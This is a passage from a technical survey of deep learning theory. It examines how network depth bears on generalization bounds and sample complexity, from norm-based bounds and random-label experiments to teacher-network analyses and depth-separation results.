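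Bounding spectral norms alone is not enough to make a guarantee independent of width. Golowich and colleagues showed this with a layer that multiplies each of h inputs by its own weight and outputs the largest result. Each of the m training examples has only one nonzero input, and the examples are spread evenly over the h inputs. A spectral norm of 1 allows all h weights to have size 1, so each weight can be chosen to fit the random signs assigned to its own m/h examples. Each weight then contributes about √(m/h), for a total of about √(hm), and dividing by m gives a Rademacher complexity of order √(h/m). A Frobenius norm of 1 would limit h weights of equal size to 1/√h each, which removes the dependence on h.

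For more than one layer, this construction needs a nonlinearity that compares all the units in a layer instead of acting on each separately. *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* showed that limiting the hidden layer's spectral norm is also not enough in general for networks with one hidden layer (L = 2). It also showed that this limit is enough for sufficiently smooth nonlinearities, including in deeper networks, and for certain convolutional networks.

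*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) proves a guarantee that limits the Frobenius norm of only the first layer and places a weaker limit, on the spectral norm, on the others. The number of examples required does not depend explicitly on depth or width, but it grows exponentially with the norms.

Spectral norms alone can be enough when a network has few inputs. They limit the slope of the whole network to ΠS, and Golowich and colleagues note that this gives a gap of order B·ΠS/(γ·m^(1/n)) for n inputs, whatever the depth or the width of the hidden layers. But halving this gap takes 2^n times as much data, which is about 10³⁰ times as much for 100 inputs.

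### Sparse and low-rank layers

Bounds that use the Frobenius norm are especially loose for convolutional layers. The full matrix of such a layer contains a copy of the filter for every position, so with d positions its Frobenius norm is √d times that of the filter. These factors multiply across layers. In *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Sparse Neural Networks* (2023), Galanti, Xu and colleagues modified the √L proof to use the norms of the filters instead.

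Galanti and colleagues give the example of a network in which each unit combines two neighboring units from the layer below, without overlap, so that L layers cover 2^L pixels. If no pixel is much brighter than the average, their bound is smaller than the original by a factor of about 2^(L(L−1)/4), or about 6 million for ten layers, though it still contains the factor √L. The proof also works if every position has its own filter, so the improvement comes from each unit having few inputs. They conclude that networks don't need to share weights between positions to generalize well.

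Low-rank layers offer another way to reduce the product. A matrix of rank r has a Frobenius norm of up to √r times its spectral norm. Training often reduces the top layers of a ten-category classifier to rank 9. With ten layers of rank 9, ΠF can be up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times ΠS. *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers* (2024) avoids multiplying the rank factors across layers and obtains a factor of L·r·√h, which is 900 for ten such layers of width 100.

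*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) points out that that figure leaves out constants that still grow exponentially with depth, although a more careful proof might remove them. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) studies a different family of function classes and finds an explicit depth factor of at most about √L in favorable cases and L in others.

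## Whether the success of deep networks contradicts the bounds, from 2017

The 152-layer network that won the 2015 ImageNet contest learned from 1,281,167 images. Suppose that all its norms, its margin and the length of its inputs were exactly 1, so that the product of norms did no harm. With constants and logarithms left out, the L^(3/2) bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky would then allow a gap of

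152^(3/2) / √1,281,167 = 1,874 / 1,132 ≈ 1.66.

The bound is therefore vacuous even in this very favorable case. The real network's top-1 error on new images was 21.43%, so its gap was at most 21.43 percentage points.

Some authors see a conflict between the bounds and the success of deep networks. He and Tao (2020), in *Recent advances in deep learning theory*, describe the good performance of very large networks as a "cloud" over complexity-based learning theory. Pan and Zhang (2022), in *On the Study of Sample Complexity for Polynomial Neural Networks*, consider networks deeper than about the cube root of m (109 layers for ImageNet), where the L^(3/2) bound is vacuous. They take this to mean that more data can't reduce the error of such a network, which they call inconsistent with experience.

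But for a network of fixed depth, the bound still falls as m grows. With 152 layers, it drops below 1 at about 3.5 million images.

### What would contradict a bound

A result contradicts an upper bound only if it shows that the gap exceeds the bound more often than the stated probability δ allows. A network that does well with fewer examples than the bound calls for does not contradict it, because the bound gives a number of examples that is enough, and fewer may also work.

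Only a method that succeeds on all distributions would contradict a worst-case lower bound, and ImageNet is a single distribution.

The image results do show that a bound should not be used as a forecast. With the norms and the margin fixed, the L^(3/2) bound grows by a factor of 9.5 between 34 and 152 layers, and the number of examples it requires grows by a factor of 89. Someone who took this as a prediction would have advised against the deeper network, but the residual network's error on the same images fell from 25.03% to 21.43%.

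A tighter bound isn't necessarily a better forecast. Under the same assumptions, the √L bound by Golowich and colleagues allows a gap of only 1.1 percentage points at 152 layers. But if each layer's Frobenius norm is 1.03 instead of 1, the product of the norms is 89, and the bound is nearly vacuous again. Because the result depends almost entirely on the norms, the useful test is to measure them in trained networks.

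### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran the experiment that started much of this debate. They replaced the label of every training image with a random one and trained standard networks without changing the training settings. Training took only a small constant factor longer, although they had expected it to stall or slow down a lot because the labels no longer had any relationship to the images.

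These are their results for CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and no weight decay, dropout or altered copies of the images:

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (L = 5) | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected (L = 4) | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
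| Fully connected (L = 2) | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

With the true labels, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy. The Inception network therefore had a gap between training and test accuracy of about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. The architecture, the number of weights, the number of examples, the images and the training algorithm were the same in both runs. A bound on the gap that depends only on these things has to hold for both runs, so it can't be smaller than 90 points.

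Networks can fit random labels, which rules out any explanation based only on the class of networks. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why. If the networks that training can reach formed a simple class, the gap between training error and true error would be small even for random labels. True error on random labels is necessarily high, so training error would be high too. It was close to zero, so the class is not simple, yet the network does well on real labels.

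The experiment also comes close to directly measuring Rademacher complexity, which is the ability to match random signs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this complexity is close to its maximum of 1 for these networks.

This memorization doesn't require a deep network. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2m + n weights can fit any labels on m examples with n inputs each. For the CIFAR-10 training images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels as in their experiments, that is about 102,000 weights. They also describe a k-layer version with width proportional to m/k. Their fully connected networks with two and four layers both memorized nearly all the random labels. On the true labels, the deeper network had a slightly smaller gap between training and test accuracy (47.6 points against 49.5).

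On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Trained on the true labels without any explicit method against overfitting, it reached a top-1 test accuracy of 59.8%, compared with 77.84% with those methods and 0.1% for guessing. The methods help, but they can't be the main reason the network generalizes.

An explanation can pass the random-label test if it uses something that differs between the networks trained on true and random labels, such as their norms and margins. Zhang and colleagues doubted norms as an explanation. They fitted the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits with a linear method that picks the smallest weights matching every training label. Preprocessing the images raised the norm of these weights from about 220 to 390 but lowered the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

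### Bounds that rise when data are added

A generalization guarantee should at least improve with more data. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested whether norm-based bounds do. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST, with L = 5 and 1,024 units per layer, updating the weights after each example. To compare networks trained on different amounts of data, they stopped training when the network classified 99% of the training images correctly with a margin of at least 10.

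The test error fell as m^(−0.43). The product of the spectral norms grew about in proportion to m, and the distance between the final weights and their random starting values grew at least as fast as m^0.4. Both spectral-norm bounds from 2017 contain these quantities (with the starting values as the reference matrices) and grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the error would fall by a factor of 3.3 and the bounds would rise by a factor of 6.6 or more. The VC bound for the same networks is vacuous, but it shrinks as m grows.

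Choosing a different margin didn't solve the problem. With γ set to the median margin, the first term of the bound already counts half the training images as errors, and the second term still grew as m^0.48.

The bounds did better for shallower networks. With one hidden layer of 50,000 units (L = 2), they were almost flat, falling as m^(−0.066) while the test error fell as m^(−0.35). Such a difference between depths is likely when a bound contains a product of norms. If each of five norms grows only as m^0.2, their product grows in proportion to m, and dividing by the √m in the denominator still leaves a bound that grows as √m.

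The bounds don't always rise with more data. When training adjusted the weights after every batch of 32 examples instead of after each example, the bounds fell as m^(−0.23), an exponent about half that of the test error. But smaller batches gave slightly lower test errors and much higher bounds, so this was a second way the bounds moved in the opposite direction to the test error.

### A case where uniform convergence can't work

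Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that uniform convergence itself was the problem. They constructed a task where it provably fails even for a linear classifier.

Each input has two parts. A few numbers carry a weak signal that reveals the label y, which is +1 or −1. The rest are random noise with an average squared length of 32, and there are far more of these noisy numbers than training examples. Training starts from zero and takes one step, which adds up all the training inputs after multiplying each by its label. The classifier then gives roughly these outputs:

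- On a new input, the signal contributes 4y. The noise stored in the weights has almost nothing in common with the new noise, so the output is about 4y and the answer is right.
- On a training input, the weights contain a copy of that input's own noise, which adds about 32y. The output is about 36y, and the answer is right.
- On a training input with its noise multiplied by −1, the stored copy subtracts 32y. The output is about −28y, and the answer is wrong.

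Flipping the noise in every training example therefore gives a second sample on which the classifier is always wrong. The noise is symmetric around zero, so the flipped sample is exactly as likely as the original.

A uniform convergence guarantee can fail on a fraction δ of samples, but on the rest it must hold for every classifier. If δ is at most 1/4, the rest include at least one sample along with its flipped version. The classifier trained on the original sample has a true error near zero but an error of 100% on the flipped one. The guarantee must therefore allow a gap of nearly 1 between true error and error on a sample. This is true even if the class contains only the classifiers that training produces, all of which have very low true error.

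Nagarajan and Kolter also tested a real network, a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. They trained it to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell steadily as the number of training examples rose from about 4,000 to 65,000. They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The network misclassified all of these points.

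This result doesn't conflict with the classical theorems that uniform convergence is necessary for learning. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that those theorems concern learnability as a whole, while the puzzle concerns one algorithm on one distribution. The construction also doesn't show that deep networks are special, because its examples have L = 1 and L = 2. It leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay or a similar penalty. The usual PAC-Bayes bounds also fail in the same examples.

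Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny irregularities near the training points. These irregularities would hardly affect the test error, but a uniform guarantee would have to account for them.

### Which measures follow changes in depth

A vacuous bound might still rank networks correctly. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 measures, some from bounds and some from experiments. The researchers trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven settings with three possible values each. One setting was depth. The networks had two, four or eight blocks of three layers plus a final layer, so L was 7, 13 or 25. Training stopped at the same training loss for every network, because differences in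 loss would otherwise have predicted much of the generalization gap.

To isolate one setting, they compared networks that differed only in that setting and checked whether the network with the higher measure also had the larger gap. The score is 1 if the two rankings always agree, −1 if they always disagree and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Measure | Score when only depth changes | Average over all seven settings |
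|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.909 | −0.154 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.908 | −0.434 |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.758 | 0.121 |
| Path norm | 0.934 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.816 | 0.398 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.824 | 0.516 |

Path norm multiplies the squared weights along each route from an input to an output, then adds up the products. Sharpness depends on the smallest change to the weights that raises the training error to 10%.

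The rule that a deeper network has a smaller gap scores 0.909, meaning it is right in about 95% of the comparisons. So between 7 and 25 layers, extra depth nearly always reduced the gap itself, not just the test error. The spectral-norm bound almost always ranked the networks backwards. This result is much stronger evidence against using the bound as a forecast than the ImageNet results, which didn't hold the other settings fixed.

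The high scores also warrant caution. Path norm scores barely higher on depth than "deeper is better", a rule that explains nothing. With only three depths, any quantity that happens to shrink as layers are added will score well.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected that averages hide failures. It argued that a theory that predicts the effect of depth should work for every change of depth, not just most. The paper compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and discarded pairs whose difference in error was within the noise.

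Each measure was wrong every time for at least one change of depth. On CIFAR-10, no measure was much better than a coin flip at predicting the effect of depth, even on average. One of the better measures, a version of sharpness, worked when the depth setting went from 3 to 4 and failed completely from 4 to 5. Dziugaite and colleagues note that the two studies looked at different networks. Most networks in the earlier study used dropout, for instance, and theirs did not.

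Small changes in training can also change a measure greatly. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing that many of these measures are fragile, trained a 50-layer residual network on pictures of clothing. With Adam, a common training algorithm, and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was around 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.001, it started between 100,000 and a million, then fell by a factor of 10,000 as the training set grew. The test error hardly differed. If the learning rate can change the path norm a million-fold with little effect on the error, the path norm's good score on depth may be partly due to how Jiang and colleagues happened to train their networks.

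### How far a signal really stretches

One reply keeps norm-based guarantees but replaces the product of norms, which is a worst case over all possible inputs. For example, a linear network with two units per layer could have odd layers that double the first number and halve the second, and even layers that do the opposite. Every layer has a spectral norm of 2, so at 152 layers the product of norms is about 6 × 10⁴⁵. Yet adjacent layers cancel out, so no run of layers stretches any input by more than a factor of 2.

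Arora, Ge, Neyshabur and Zhang used a similar observation in 2018, in *Stronger Generalization Bounds for Deep Nets via a Compression Approach*. If noise added in one layer fades as it passes through later layers, small changes to the layers have little effect on the output, and a network with a shorter description can produce nearly the same outputs. The bound then depends on the length of that description. In a survey of existing bounds, Nagarajan and Kolter list this bound as small, and polynomial in both depth and width. But it covers only the compressed network, not the original trained one.

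Wei and Ma (2020), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, obtained a guarantee for the original network, provided that it uses smooth nonlinearities instead of ReLUs. They measure two quantities on the training examples. One is t, the greatest length of any input or hidden layer's output. The other is σ, the most that any run of consecutive layers can stretch a small change to its input. If t and σ are at least 1 and the margin isn't tiny, the main term in a simplified version of their bound is

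L³ · σ² · t · (1 + Σⱼ Gⱼ^(2/3))^(3/2) / √m,

where Gⱼ is again the sum of the lengths of the incoming weight vectors in layer j.

The lower bounds that make a product of norms unavoidable apply to classes defined by norms alone. Wei and Ma avoid these bounds by adding conditions on how the network behaves on the data. The theory needs a class fixed in advance, but these conditions can't be known before seeing the data. Wei and Ma therefore replace the loss with one that equals the original where the conditions hold and rises toward its maximum where they fail. The new loss is never lower than the original, and the two are equal on the training data, so a guarantee for the new loss also covers the original.

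For the 152-layer example above, with inputs of length 1 and a margin of 1, the number multiplying 1/√m falls from about 10⁴⁹ in the L^(3/2) bound to about 10¹¹ in the new one, which is still vacuous unless m reaches about 10²². If all the sizes are 1, the new bound's main term grows as L^(4.5), faster than L^(3/2). So the new bound is better only when the product of norms is large, as it usually is.

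Wei and Ma also tested whether the quantities in their bound matter in practice. In a 16-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the leading term of the full bound was far larger without batch normalization than with it. Penalizing the stretch directly during training improved test performance. These results support the choice of quantities in the bound, but not the size of the guarantee.

### Guarantees below the level of guessing

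Some bounds do give informative numbers, and most of them rely on short descriptions. Suppose that a code chosen in advance describes a trained network in k bits. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error exceeds the training error by at most

√((k·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

To guarantee a gap of at most 10 percentage points on ImageNet with 95% confidence, the network's description length k can be at most about 37,000 bits, or less than 5 kilobytes. The 152-layer ResNet has about 60 million weights, or 1.9 billion bits at 32 bits each, so meeting that limit would require compressing it by a factor of about 52,000. Depth doesn't appear in the formula, so an extra layer increases the data needed only if it makes the description longer.

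Random noise can shorten the description, because a network that tolerates noise doesn't need precise weights. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), Dziugaite and Roy started from a trained network and adjusted the noise in its weights to make a PAC-Bayes bound as small as possible. Nagarajan and Kolter's survey lists this bound as non-vacuous on MNIST, and a 2019 bound by Zhou and colleagues, which adds compression, as non-vacuous on ImageNet. Both bounds apply to the altered, noisy network. In the linear example with two-part inputs, such a change would amount to deleting the stored noise, which would make a small bound easy to get. But the example also proves that no uniform convergence argument can extend that bound to the original classifier.

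In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion weights. They restricted training to a small number of adjustable directions so that the trained models would compress well. Larger models compressed better and got better bounds, the opposite of what one would expect from counting weights.

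Those bounds were vacuous for models beyond about a billion weights, and the compressed models generated poor text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) improved on this by counting tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of documents as examples. Tokens in a text aren't independent, so the proof uses martingales, a tool for sequences in which each step can depend on the earlier ones. A training set has far more tokens than documents, and a larger m allows a longer description, so the models needed less compression. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights and generates good text.

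A tight bound does not necessarily explain why a network generalizes, though. Zhang and Louis analyzed a set of very tight compression bounds that Lotfi and colleagues had published for image classifiers in 2022. Most of the bound came from the training error of the compressed network, which was large and grew toward the test error as data were added. The complexity term stayed almost the same for any number of training examples, and for both MNIST and the much harder CIFAR-10. Zhang and Louis argue that such a bound mostly measures the quality of the compression.

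They had more success with a bound that ignores the training process. It depends on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training set. They estimated this probability using the theory of very wide networks. The bound was non-vacuous, correctly ranked three datasets by difficulty, and fell along with the error as the training set grew. But it can't account for anything that depends on the training method.

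Neither the language-model bounds nor these tests isolate the effect of depth. Larger language models are usually both deeper and wider, so the comparison by Lotfi and colleagues doesn't show which of the two improved the bound. Zhang and Louis changed the data, the learning rate and the training algorithm, but kept the architecture fixed. Isolating depth would mean computing a non-vacuous bound for networks that differ only in L and seeing how many more examples each extra layer requires.

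## How much data a task generated by a deep network requires, 2019 to 2025

The rule that generates the labels can also have layers, and a deeper rule may take more examples to learn, however good the learner is. To study this, theorists label data with a random deep network, often called the teacher, and work out how many examples another learner needs to predict the labels. In this section, L is the number of layers of weights in the teacher, whereas earlier it mostly meant the depth of the network that learns.

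Drawing the teacher at random also allows an average-case guarantee, which covers a typical draw. A worst-case guarantee has to cover every network in a class, including the table-storing network that packs 152 binary digits into a single weight. A random draw almost never produces such a network.

### Counting nats instead of weights

In 2022, Jeon and Van Roy analyzed the best possible learner for this setting. It starts with the distribution from which the teacher's weights were drawn (the prior), applies Bayes' rule exactly after every example, and has unlimited computing power. For each new input, it assigns a probability to every possible output. Its error is the average logarithm of the ratio of the output's true probability to the probability the learner assigned, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the label is certain and the learner gives it a probability of 90%,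 the error is about 0.1 nats.

For this learner, the expected error on the next example equals the information, in nats, that the learner gains about the teacher from that example. If the learner can already predict a label as well as the teacher can, it learns nothing new from that label. The total error over m examples therefore equals the total information gained from them.

Let H(ε) be the smallest number of nats about the teacher that allow predictions with an average error of at most ε. The sample complexity m is the number of examples at which the learner's error, averaged over all the examples so far, first drops to ε. Apart from rounding up,

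H(ε)/ε ≤ m ≤ 2·H(ε/2)/ε.

The lower limit holds because a learner whose error averages at most ε over m examples has gained at most mε nats. Its expected error never rises as examples accumulate, so it can now predict to within ε, which takes at least H(ε) nats. For the upper limit, if H(ε/2) nats are enough for an error of ε/2, the total error over m examples is at most H(ε/2), from acquiring those nats, plus mε/2. The average is therefore at most ε once m reaches 2·H(ε/2)/ε.

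In the temperature example, the true rule came from applying the tent up to 20 times. If all 20 possible rules are equally likely, identifying the right one takes ln 20, or 3.0, nats of information, and 60 readings are enough for an average error of 0.1 nats. With up to 40 applications, identifying the rule takes 3.7 nats, and 74 readings are enough for the same error. Extra layers take very little information to describe because every layer is a copy of the same tent. Describing a teacher with its own random weights in each layer takes much more information.

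### An equal share of the error for each layer

An approximate description of a deep teacher has a small error in each layer, which later layers may magnify. Worst-case proofs allow for the greatest possible magnification. A large square matrix of random weights, scaled to preserve the average squared length of a signal, has a spectral norm of about 2, so an error could in principle double at every layer.

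That would require the error to point in the direction that each later matrix stretches most, which is extremely unlikely because the later weights are random and independent of the error. On average, such a matrix leaves the squared length of the error unchanged, and a ReLU can't increase it. Jeon and Van Roy's argument requires only that no layer increase the expected squared distance between two inputs.

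They then split the total error into one term per layer and bound each term as if the layer stood alone. Knowing a layer's exact input reveals at least as much about its weights as knowing an approximate input. Its immediate output, with a little noise added, is also at least as informative as the final output, up to a technical adjustment in the proof. If each layer's own error is at most ε/L, the total is at most ε, so

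H(ε) for the whole teacher ≤ the sum over all layers of H(ε/L) for that layer.

The number of nats this extra precision adds depends on the kind of layer. In a ReLU layer with a fixed number of weights, the nats per weight grow only with the logarithm of the precision, so dividing the error by L adds about log L nats to each weight. If errors could double at every layer, the early weights would have to be about 2^L times as precise, which would add about L bits per weight. The VC bound for ReLU networks has the same kind of depth factor.

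Learning from a random ReLU teacher with W weights therefore takes at most on the order of W/ε examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. This has the same form as the old rule of ten examples per weight for 10% error, although the error here is measured in nats. If the number of weights is fixed, this bound depends on depth only through logarithmic factors, unlike the VC bound. If each layer adds weights, the bound grows in proportion to depth, whereas the VC bound grows with the square of depth.

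Counting weights is useless for very wide teachers, so the second result limits their total size. Each layer adds up N simple functions with random signs, and the magnitudes of their weights add up to √c. The nats needed for one such layer are inversely proportional to the error allowed. Dividing the error by L multiplies the cost of each layer by L, and there are L layers, so the total grows as L²:

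m ≤ 2c·L²·ln(2N)/(σ²ε²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. With c = 10, σ² = 1, ε = 0.1 and a million functions per layer, this is 2.9 million examples for ten layers and 290 million for a hundred. A thousand times as many functions per layer would raise the ten-layer figure only to 4.3 million. Under worst-case reasoning, the number of examples would grow exponentially with depth, and even under the data-dependent bound by Wei and Ma it can grow as the ninth power.

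The amount of data required grows even more slowly under a different prior. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning*, Jeon, Zhu and Van Roy (2021) draw the weights of ReLU teacher networks from a suitably scaled Dirichlet distribution, which concentrates most of the weight on a few connections. Their bound on the number of samples is linear in depth, up to logarithmic factors, and doesn't depend on width.

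All three results are upper bounds for a learner that knows the prior. They show that a deep random teacher doesn't require exponentially many examples, but not that a deeper teacher requires more examples than a shallow one. Proving the latter would take a lower bound on H(ε) that grows with L.

### Recovering the weights is harder than predicting

Yang and Honorio (2020), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Feed-Forward Fully-Connected Deep Networks*, proved a lower bound that grows with depth, but it applies to finding the teacher's exact weights. A coin flip decides the label, and their teacher network turns the label into an input with p numbers. The first layer gives each number one of two possible values. Each of the other L − 1 layers shuffles the first r numbers, shrinks the rest and adds noise.

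There are (r!)^(L−1)·2^p such teachers, all equally likely. Each example provides at most a constant number of nats of information, so the number of examples needed to identify the right teacher grows with the logarithm of this count, which is of order L·r·log r + p. With p = 20, r = 10 and noise of variance 1, any method given 40 or fewer examples fails at least half the time when the teacher has ten shuffling layers. With 100 shuffling layers, the threshold rises to 380 examples.

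For prediction, the threshold is six examples at either depth. Ten shuffles in a row are equivalent to some single shuffle, so a learner can predict just as well without knowing what each layer did. The lower bound for prediction is of order r·log r + p, which does not depend on the depth L.

Even this bound is weak, because it guarantees only that the learner's error exceeds the best possible error by some positive amount, which is about 10⁻²⁷ for ten shuffling layers. The layers are also linear, so adding more of them doesn't expand what the teacher can compute. Still, the example shows how loose an upper bound can be. Yang and Honorio calculate that, for the same matrices, the PAC-Bayes bound grows roughly as the cube of depth, and the depth-independent bound by Golowich and colleagues grows by a factor of about r², here 100, with each layer.

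### A slower rate, and what it means for depth

Golestaneh, Taheri and Lederer (2024), in *How many samples are needed to train a deep neural network?*, proved a lower bound for ReLU teachers with nonlinear layers. It is a worst-case bound that applies to ideal and practical learners alike. The inputs are random, and the labels contain noise. The magnitudes of all the weights after the first layer add up to at most V, and those entering each first-layer unit add up to at most 1. With n inputs, the average squared error on the hardest teacher is at least of order

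(V/(L − 1))^(L−1) · √(log n / m).

The error therefore can't be guaranteed to fall faster than 1/√m, whereas in ordinary linear regression the squared error falls as 1/m.

Depth enters only through the first factor, and its effect depends on how the weight limit changes as layers are added. The required number of examples grows as the square of this factor:

| Layers (L) | Squared factor, V = 10 in total | Squared factor, V = 2 per layer after the first |
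|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 4 |
| 3 | 625 | 16 |
| 5 | 1,526 | 256 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 million |
| 21 | 10⁻¹² | 10¹² |

If the total weight is fixed, the bound rises with depth at first and then falls sharply, because a small amount of weight spread over many layers can produce only tiny outputs. If the weight per layer is fixed, the bound grows exponentially with depth.

The exponential growth comes from the scale of the teachers' outputs, so it isn't evidence that deep structure is hard to learn. The hard teachers in the proof have no negative weights after the first layer, so all the later ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged. Each teacher is effectively a two-layer network that adds up the ReLUs of a few inputs and multiplies the sum by a large number. The learner has to find out which inputs matter, and the extra layers only magnify the output and any error in it.

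The 1/√m rate is also consistent with the W/ε result, under which the error falls as 1/m. Jeon and Van Roy get the 1/m rate for a fixed number of weights, while their bound for very wide teachers also falls as 1/√m. The hard teachers of Golestaneh and colleagues use a number of inputs that grows with √m and can't exceed a tenth of all the inputs, so if the total number of inputs is fixed, the proof stops working once m is large enough.

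### Deeper teachers need more examples per weight

The clearest evidence that deeper random teachers are harder to learn comes from *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), which calculates the error itself, rather than an upper or lower bound, in the limit of very large networks. The learner has the same architecture as the teacher, knows the distribution from which the teacher's weights were drawn, and makes the best possible use of the data. The width is proportional to the input dimension, and the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights.

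They compared teachers with two, three and four layers, each with hidden layers as wide as the input. They divided the number of examples by the number of hidden layers, which here amounts to counting examples per weight. At the same number of examples per weight, the learner's error was higher for deeper teachers, and it needed more examples per weight to begin recovering the teacher's weights. The total data required therefore grew faster than the number of hidden layers.

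The learner's weights begin to resemble the teacher's only beyond a certain amount of data. Their overlap is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match. In calculations for teachers with up to six layers, the overlap was highest in the first hidden layer and fell with each layer after it. In a three-layer teacher with a more standard nonlinearity, the first layer also needed less data than the second to begin aligning.

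The formula for the error helps explain why depth makes these teachers harder. For the nonlinearity in the comparison, an overlap of 0.9 in every hidden layer gives the following errors, as a share of the error from always guessing the average:

| Layers (L) | Error at an overlap of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 2 | at least 27% |
| 3 | at least 72% |
| 4 | at least 98% |

To predict well, the learner must estimate each layer of a deep teacher network more precisely than it would the single hidden layer of a shallow one.

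This compounding depends on the nonlinearity. To keep the calculation manageable for four or more layers, Barbier and colleagues used an S-shaped function with its linear part removed. On average, such a layer at least triples the squared distance between two nearby inputs. This breaks the condition that Jeon and Van Roy rely on, so their results don't cover these teachers. With the linear part left in, learning a three-layer teacher still took more examples per weight than learning a two-layer one.

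There is also a more general argument that an extra layer can't make the teacher easier to learn. Suppose the learner already knows the teacher's first layer. With this nonlinearity, the outputs of that layer look like fresh random inputs, so the remaining task is the same as learning a teacher with one layer fewer. A learner that doesn't know the first layer can only do worse on the remaining layers.

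The calculation uses the replica method, a technique from physics that often gives exact answers but isn't rigorous. Barbier and colleagues are confident that the result is exact for the deep teachers in the comparison, and their simulations agree closely with it. But they had to start the simulated learner at the teacher's weights, which no one could do with real data. Even with that start, they had to shrink some of the four-layer simulations from 50 inputs to 30, because in larger ones the learner never moved from its starting point.

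### What trained networks achieve

A network that starts from random weights may not find the solution the ideal learner would, even with enough data. Barbier and colleagues tested this for teacher networks with two or three layers, using Adam and a Monte Carlo method that samples weights according to how well they fit the data and the prior.

With two layers, both methods quickly approximated the teacher's function without matching its individual units, and then stalled. When all the teacher's output weights were equal, the time needed to get past this point grew exponentially with the number of inputs. When the output weights were drawn from a bell curve, the tests were inconclusive. Adam still stalled when the learner was five times as wide as the teacher, but at an error about 40% lower. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*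 (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, found that a sampler for weights of plus or minus one got stuck in the same way.

With three layers, the Monte Carlo method recovered part of the first layer, then stalled before learning the second. It progressed toward the full solution only in a small network with 50 inputs. Adam didn't learn the first layer in the larger tests. Training a network to match a deeper teacher may therefore require much more computation as well as more data.

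Jeon and colleagues found that, for two-layer teachers, ordinary gradient training with an automatic choice of width came close to their bounds for the ideal learner. They also cite proofs that no such training can efficiently learn every two-layer teacher, because for some teachers either the number of examples or the number of training steps must grow faster than any power of the number of inputs or the width. These findings are compatible because the proofs concern the worst teacher, while the experiments used random ones.

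Golestaneh and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large samples of real data, using handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 images. They fitted the test error with two curves, each a constant plus a multiple of either 1/√m or 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. The 1/√m curve fitted better for fully connected networks with two, four and five layers and for convolutional networks. But they fitted the constants separately for each network, so any effect of depth would be included in those constants. The experiments therefore support the 1/√m rate but don't show whether deeper networks need more data. The depth of the task is also unknown for these images, unlike for data generated from a hierarchical grammar.

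## Tasks on which deeper networks need fewer examples, 2023 to 2026

Even an ideal learner can need more examples when the labels come from a deeper teacher. The depth of the learning network also matters, because a network that is too shallow for its task may need far more data than a deeper one. In this section, L is again the number of layers in the learning network.

### Easy to represent, hard to learn

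The first theorems about the advantages of depth concerned network size rather than the amount of training data. In 2016, Matus Telgarsky proved that some functions need exponentially more units in a shallow network than in a deep one. As *From Approximation to Emergence* presents it, his argument repeatedly applies the tent function from the temperature example to its own output. Applying it 20 times takes 21 layers and 40 hidden units, and produces a rule with 1,048,576 boundaries. The output of a two-layer ReLU network can bend only once per hidden unit, and each straight piece can cross zero only once, so the network needs more than a million hidden units to produce as many boundaries.

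In the same year, Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir found functions of many inputs that three-layer networks can approximate with a moderate number of units. To approximate the same functions, two-layer networks need a number of units that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The functions depend only on the input vector's distance from the origin.

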